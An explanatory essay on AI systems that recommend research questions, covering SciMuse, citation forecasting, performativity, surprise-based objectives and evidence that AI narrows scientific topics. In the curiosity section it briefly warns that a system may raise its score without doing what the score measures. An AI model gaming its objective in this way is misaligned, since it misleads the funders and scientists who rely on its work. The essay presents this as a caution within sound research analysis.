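Researchers deciding whether to study damp, exhaust or stoves first can now ask an AI for suggestions. Khosrowi's *Automating Pursuitworthiness* distinguishes AI systems that carry out research tasks people have set from newer ones that help set the tasks. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example of the first kind. Systems of the second kind forecast discoveries or recommend questions, hypotheses and experiments. It is unclear how many scientists will follow their advice, and Khosrowi regards widespread use as speculative for now. But any system that ranks research questions needs a measure of which ones are worth pursuing, and its developers have to get that measure from data.

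### From published papers to a recommendation

*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) describes SciMuse, which suggests joint projects to pairs of researchers. It starts from a list of 123,128 scientific concepts that Gu and Krenn extracted from the titles and abstracts of 2.44 million papers. A two-word phrase had to occur in at least nine papers to be considered, and a longer one in at least six. SciMuse links two concepts if any of 58 million papers mentions both, and records how many citations those papers received.

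A neural network then looks for promising pairs of concepts that no paper has combined. Gu and Krenn (2024) had developed this method for optics and quantum physics in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*. They described each pair by 141 numbers, such as how many other concepts each concept was linked to and how many citations it had. They trained the network on pairs that nobody had combined by 2016 to predict which would pass a set number of citations by 2019, then tested it on what happened between 2019 and 2022.

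Given one pair that passed the threshold and one that did not, the network's accuracy in picking the one that passed was usually above 90 per cent. But most pairs get no citations because nobody studies them. The 10 million pairs in the test averaged 0.029 citations each. When Gu and Krenn tested the network only on pairs that somebody did study, its accuracy in telling those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer fell to about 67 per cent. The network seems to be much better at predicting what scientists will work on than which of that work others will cite.

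SciMuse takes one concept from each researcher's recent papers, ranks the possible pairs, and has GPT-4 write a project around a highly ranked pair. It uses a threshold of 10 citations within three years. Each step relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the value of the research.

| Step | Proxy | What it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listing concepts | The phrase occurs in at least six or nine papers | Established topics |
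| Finding gaps | No paper has combined the two concepts | New combinations of familiar ideas |
| Ranking the gaps | At least 10 citations within three years | Topics that many researchers notice quickly |
| Writing the project | A prompt that asks for something "creative and surprising" | Surprise and collaboration between fields |
| Judging the result | Group leaders' ratings of how interesting it is | The curiosity of senior scientists |

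These are all reasonable things to want from research, but they are different from reducing the number of children in hospital. A study showing that the city's repairs would prevent 70 admissions in its poorest district might be unsurprising and receive few citations.

The proxies can also conflict. Gu and Krenn asked 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate 4,451 of SciMuse's ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). The average was 2.40, and about a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or 5. Ideas based on concept pairs with high predicted citations averaged 2.35, compared with 2.45 for randomly chosen pairs, though this difference could be due to chance. But ideas that used highly cited concepts tended to have higher predicted impact and lower interest ratings, so a developer who switched from one proxy to the other would recommend different research. The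 developer could not determine which proxy was better by collecting more data on citations or ratings.

### When likely research passes for worthwhile research

Khosrowi mainly criticises developers for moving too easily from predicting research to recommending it. Whether anyone will connect two ideas depends partly on the ideas, but also on who has funding, which work is visible and which experts know each other. A system that predicts accurately has to learn all these influences. Suppose transport institutes have money and air-quality data, while hardly anyone pays for research on housing. The system would correctly predict many papers linking asthma to exhaust and few linking it to damp. If it therefore recommended research on exhaust, it would be treating funding as a sign of merit. Khosrowi calls this a naturalistic fallacy, and it is a version of the step from "is" to "ought" that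 Hume questioned.

Developers can also look for research that is *unlikely* to happen. Khosrowi describes a system by Sourati and Evans (2023) that takes into account who has worked on what and with whom, and uses this to suggest hypotheses that experts would probably overlook. But neither being overlooked nor being popular makes a question worth studying, since scientists have good reason to overlook the number of "e"s in a library. Sourati and Evans's suggestions are promising because their system pursues a goal that people supplied, which is to find materials or drugs with properties that researchers already want.

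Like the forecasts of the vote on the low-emission zone, recommendations can bring about what they predict, which Khosrowi calls performativity. Suppose a system lists 100 promising topics, of which 20 would have reached 10 citations without the list. Funders trust the list and pay for work on every topic, and 60 reach 10 citations. Of those 60, 40 succeeded because they were on the list, though the system seems to have been right about all 60. Some scientists might instead avoid the listed topics because they expect too much competition.

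Gu and Krenn's tests avoid this problem because nobody who wrote the papers had seen the forecasts. Once scientists start using such a system, its accuracy will depend on both how well it predicts research and how much it influences it. Khosrowi calls for experiments on how these systems change what scientists do. A funder could run one that separates prediction from influence by publishing a random half of the list and withholding the rest. If 30 of the 50 published topics and 10 of the 50 withheld ones reached the threshold, about 20 of the 30 successes would be due to publication. The funder still would not know whether those extra 20 topics had deserved the money.

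Khosrowi lists five effects that a system could have:

- **Acceleration:** scientists do research sooner that they would have done anyway.
- **Expansion:** they do worthwhile research that they would not otherwise have done.
- **Misdirection:** they do research that is not worth doing and that they would not otherwise have done.
- **Foreclosure:** they fail to do worthwhile research that they would otherwise have done.
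- **Prevention:** they avoid research that is not worth doing and that they would otherwise have done.

Expansion and misdirection, like foreclosure and prevention, differ only in whether the research is worthwhile. Suppose a system persuaded researchers to drop a study of whether the city's repairs work. This would be foreclosure for a council that sets *w* at 4, because the study was the more valuable of the two it could fund, but prevention for a council that sets *w* at 0.5, because no result of the study could have changed its decision. Because the classification depends on *w*, nobody could make it from publication records alone.

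Khosrowi has four doubts about the obvious solution, which is for people to state their goals and for the system to recommend research that serves them. People cannot state all their values in advance, because they often discover them during an inquiry. The proxies may reflect other values that users do not notice. Researchers in a hurry to publish may not stop to reflect on their values. And most existing systems do not let users specify values, although Google's AI co-scientist, which generates and ranks hypotheses, accepts a detailed description of the research problem.

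The first doubt seems answerable, because people can ask again when their goals change. The second is more serious. A system that calculated the value of information could recommend studying the zone when the weight is 1 and the repairs when it is 4. But a system trained on citations would give both councils the same list, and asking it to prioritize the poorest district might change the wording of its suggestions more than their order.

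### Turning curiosity and surprise into objectives

In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) hope to build artificial scientists with their own motives. They want computable definitions of curiosity, surprise and interest, which would have to apply to machines as well as people.

Programmers have already built a simple kind of curiosity into AI agents. In many computer games, a player has to do a great deal before scoring any points, so an agent that learns only from its score gets little guidance. Researchers instead rewarded agents for taking actions whose consequences the agents could not yet predict well. Krenn and Champion report that such agents learned to play many games without using the score.

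There are two common measures of surprise. Shannon's surprisal depends on how improbable a result was:

Surprisal = −log₂ P(result)

Bayesian surprise measures how much the result changes one's beliefs. The sum runs over the hypotheses *h* under consideration:

Bayesian surprise = Σ P(*h* | result) × log₂ [P(*h* | result) / P(*h*)]

Suppose a broken air sensor shows one of 1,024 numbers at random. Every reading has a surprisal of 10 bits but a Bayesian surprise of zero, because it doesn't change the observer's beliefs. A trial that raises the probability that damp causes asthma from 0.5 to 0.9 has a Bayesian surprise of about 0.53 bits. If that result had a probability of 0.5, its surprisal was 1 bit. An AI would therefore choose the broken sensor if it maximised surprisal and the trial if it maximised Bayesian surprise.

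Bayesian surprise is the better objective here. But its expected value is Lindley's measure of information, so it too depends on someone choosing which questions the system represents as uncertain.

Interest is harder to define. Psychologists tend to say people find things interesting if they are new and complex but still seem comprehensible. Krenn and Champion admit that even with more than 4,000 rated ideas from SciMuse, they cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. They would also have to decide who should be able to comprehend an idea. SciMuse's raters gave lower scores to projects with researchers whose work was further from their own. Gu and Krenn cannot tell whether the raters disliked distant collaborations or just preferred their own subjects, but an AI that maximised such ratings might keep scientists close to what they already study.

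Krenn and Champion describe an older experiment, Chef Watson, an IBM program that invented recipes. Its developers defined creativity as novelty plus usefulness. They measured novelty by Bayesian surprise and usefulness by how pleasant a dish should taste, based on flavour data. Professional chefs found many of the recipes both novel and pleasant. But the developers could equally have defined "useful" as cheap, nutritious or quick to cook, and the program would then have invented different dishes. A scientific version would also need a goal that determines which discoveries count as useful.

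So these objectives still contain a judgement of importance, which somebody made when choosing the questions, the audience or the meaning of "useful". A funder might reasonably think that research guided by surprise benefits people most in the long run, and use a surprise-seeking AI for that reason. But the funder would have to check that the AI's work was having that benefit, because, as Krenn and Champion recognise, a system may learn to raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

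Krenn and Champion think that people should set the "grand directions" of research and allocate resources, guided by ethics and the needs of society, even if artificial scientists could explore the universe without human input. They also worry that a hidden bias in an artificial scientist's design might lead it to leave whole areas unexplored. People who set only the grand directions might never notice. If a government made childhood asthma a priority, for example, it could receive a hundred excellent studies of exhaust and none of other possible causes.

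### How well models judge research ideas

Gu and Krenn also tested whether AI could predict which ideas the group leaders would find interesting. They showed GPT-4o pairs of ideas, with the titles of the leaders' recent papers, and asked which idea would get more interest. Its final ranking put a highly rated idea above a lower-rated one about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. About 46 per cent of GPT-4o's top five ideas had received a 4 or 5, roughly twice the share among all the ideas it ranked. GPT-4o therefore has a real but weak ability to predict what particular people value. Gu and Krenn distinguish interest from importance, and treat interest as an early sign that an idea deserves more thought.

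In a smaller test, six group leaders in physics-related fields rated ideas without knowing where they came from. Seven doctoral students had written 148 of the ideas, with ten minutes for each and no internet access. The leaders gave a 4 or 5 to 29 per cent of the students' ideas, 25 per cent of GPT-4's and 32.5 per cent of the more recent GPT-5.2's. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Stronger models now exist and may do better, but students would probably also do better with more time.

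An idea that looks good may still fail in practice. Gu and Krenn cite a study in which 79 reviewers judged AI-generated ideas about language processing to be more novel than people's ideas. They also cite a separate study with 43 participants in which the AI's ideas proved harder to carry out.

Khosrowi describes a different kind of test, in which Google's AI co-scientist did well. Biologists at Imperial College London asked it how genes move between bacteria, a problem they had already investigated in unpublished experiments. Its top hypothesis matched the mechanism they had found, and they said that some of its other hypotheses opened new lines of research. But the biologists had chosen the question, so the test shows that the system can find a good answer to a question experts consider important, not whether it can identify important questions itself.

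None of these tests followed the ideas long enough to show whether they led to valuable research. The citation forecasts came closest, but citations measure only attention from other scientists. A better test would be to fund some projects that a model rated highly and some that it did not, then compare the results years later. The organisers would have to decide beforehand what counts as a valuable result.

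### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

AI can influence which questions researchers choose even if nobody asks it for recommendations, because some questions are easier to study with it than others. Heidari and Mohseni cite evidence that research using AI covers a narrower range of topics. In the largest study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025, and used a language model to identify the 310,957 that had used AI.

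To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew samples of papers and measured the "diameter" of the region each sample covered. The typical diameter for papers that used AI was 4.63 per cent smaller than for other papers. The difference was in the same direction in all six sciences, and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. They also found that AI use was associated with 22 per cent less engagement between scientists.

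Individual scientists seem to benefit from using AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations. A young researcher could therefore have good career reasons to choose a topic that suits AI, even if the field would learn more from a wider range of topics.

Hao and colleagues' main explanation is the availability of data. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, and was almost unrelated to funding priorities or to how much impact a topic already had. If the city has hourly readings from 50 air sensors but has never surveyed its homes for damp, a researcher with a machine-learning tool will probably study exhaust, even though nobody has judged that exhaust matters more.

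The study does not show that AI *caused* the narrowing. Scientists in data-rich areas might have clustered around the same topics anyway, and also been the first to find AI useful. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers when they measured productivity, but that comparison does not show what the same people would have studied without AI. They write in their summary that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics studied by 4.63 per cent, but they measured a difference between two groups of papers. Since fewer than 1 per cent of the papers used AI, science as a whole could have become broader or narrower over the same period. Most of the AI was conventional machine learning, used to carry out research, and Hao and colleagues call their results for recent generative AI preliminary.

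Heidari and Mohseni also cite two studies, one by Doshi and Hauser and one by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, which found that people's ideas become more similar to one another when AI helps them. That is closer to what a system that recommends questions might do, though both studies were about creative ideas in general, not scientists' choice of topics.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), however, reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel and more cited, depending on how the researchers use it. This is also a correlation, and it is compatible with a narrowing range of topics. A paper is novel if it differs from earlier work, while the range of topics depends on how much the new papers differ from one another. Suppose ten teams each apply a different new algorithm to the same air-sensor data. Every paper might combine ideas in a new way, even though all ten would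 be about exhaust.

Heidari and Mohseni add that this evidence concerns current tools, and that a more capable system might deliberately vary its assumptions and methods. They want funders to keep a wide range of questions open, and they favour publicly governed models because a few companies' design choices could make some questions easier to pursue everywhere. The risk is greatest if everyone uses the same system. If 100 cities ask it which asthma study to fund and it recommends studying exhaust every time, the advice may be sensible for each city, but nobody will study damp. A system with information about all the cities could recommend different studies to them, but someone would have to decide how many cities should study each cause.

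### What the laboratories say people decide

The companies that build the most capable AI also use it for their own research. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which could complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". In the same month, Anthropic published an estimate of the share of its AI research that its model Claude "leads". The estimated share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

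These statements may both be accurate, but they do not show how much AI influences which questions get chosen. Claude could lead a project that people had chosen and were supervising. People could also set every priority at OpenAI after reading an AI's summary of which directions look promising. Each company is also reporting on itself, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

An outside evaluator could learn more from records of where each project came from, how many of the AI's proposals people rejected, and the reasons they gave. Even if the rejection rate were high, the evaluator would not know which questions the AI had left off its list. To estimate how much the list influences what teams choose, a laboratory could ask some randomly chosen teams to write down their own questions before seeing the AI's, then compare their final choices with those of teams that saw the list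 first.
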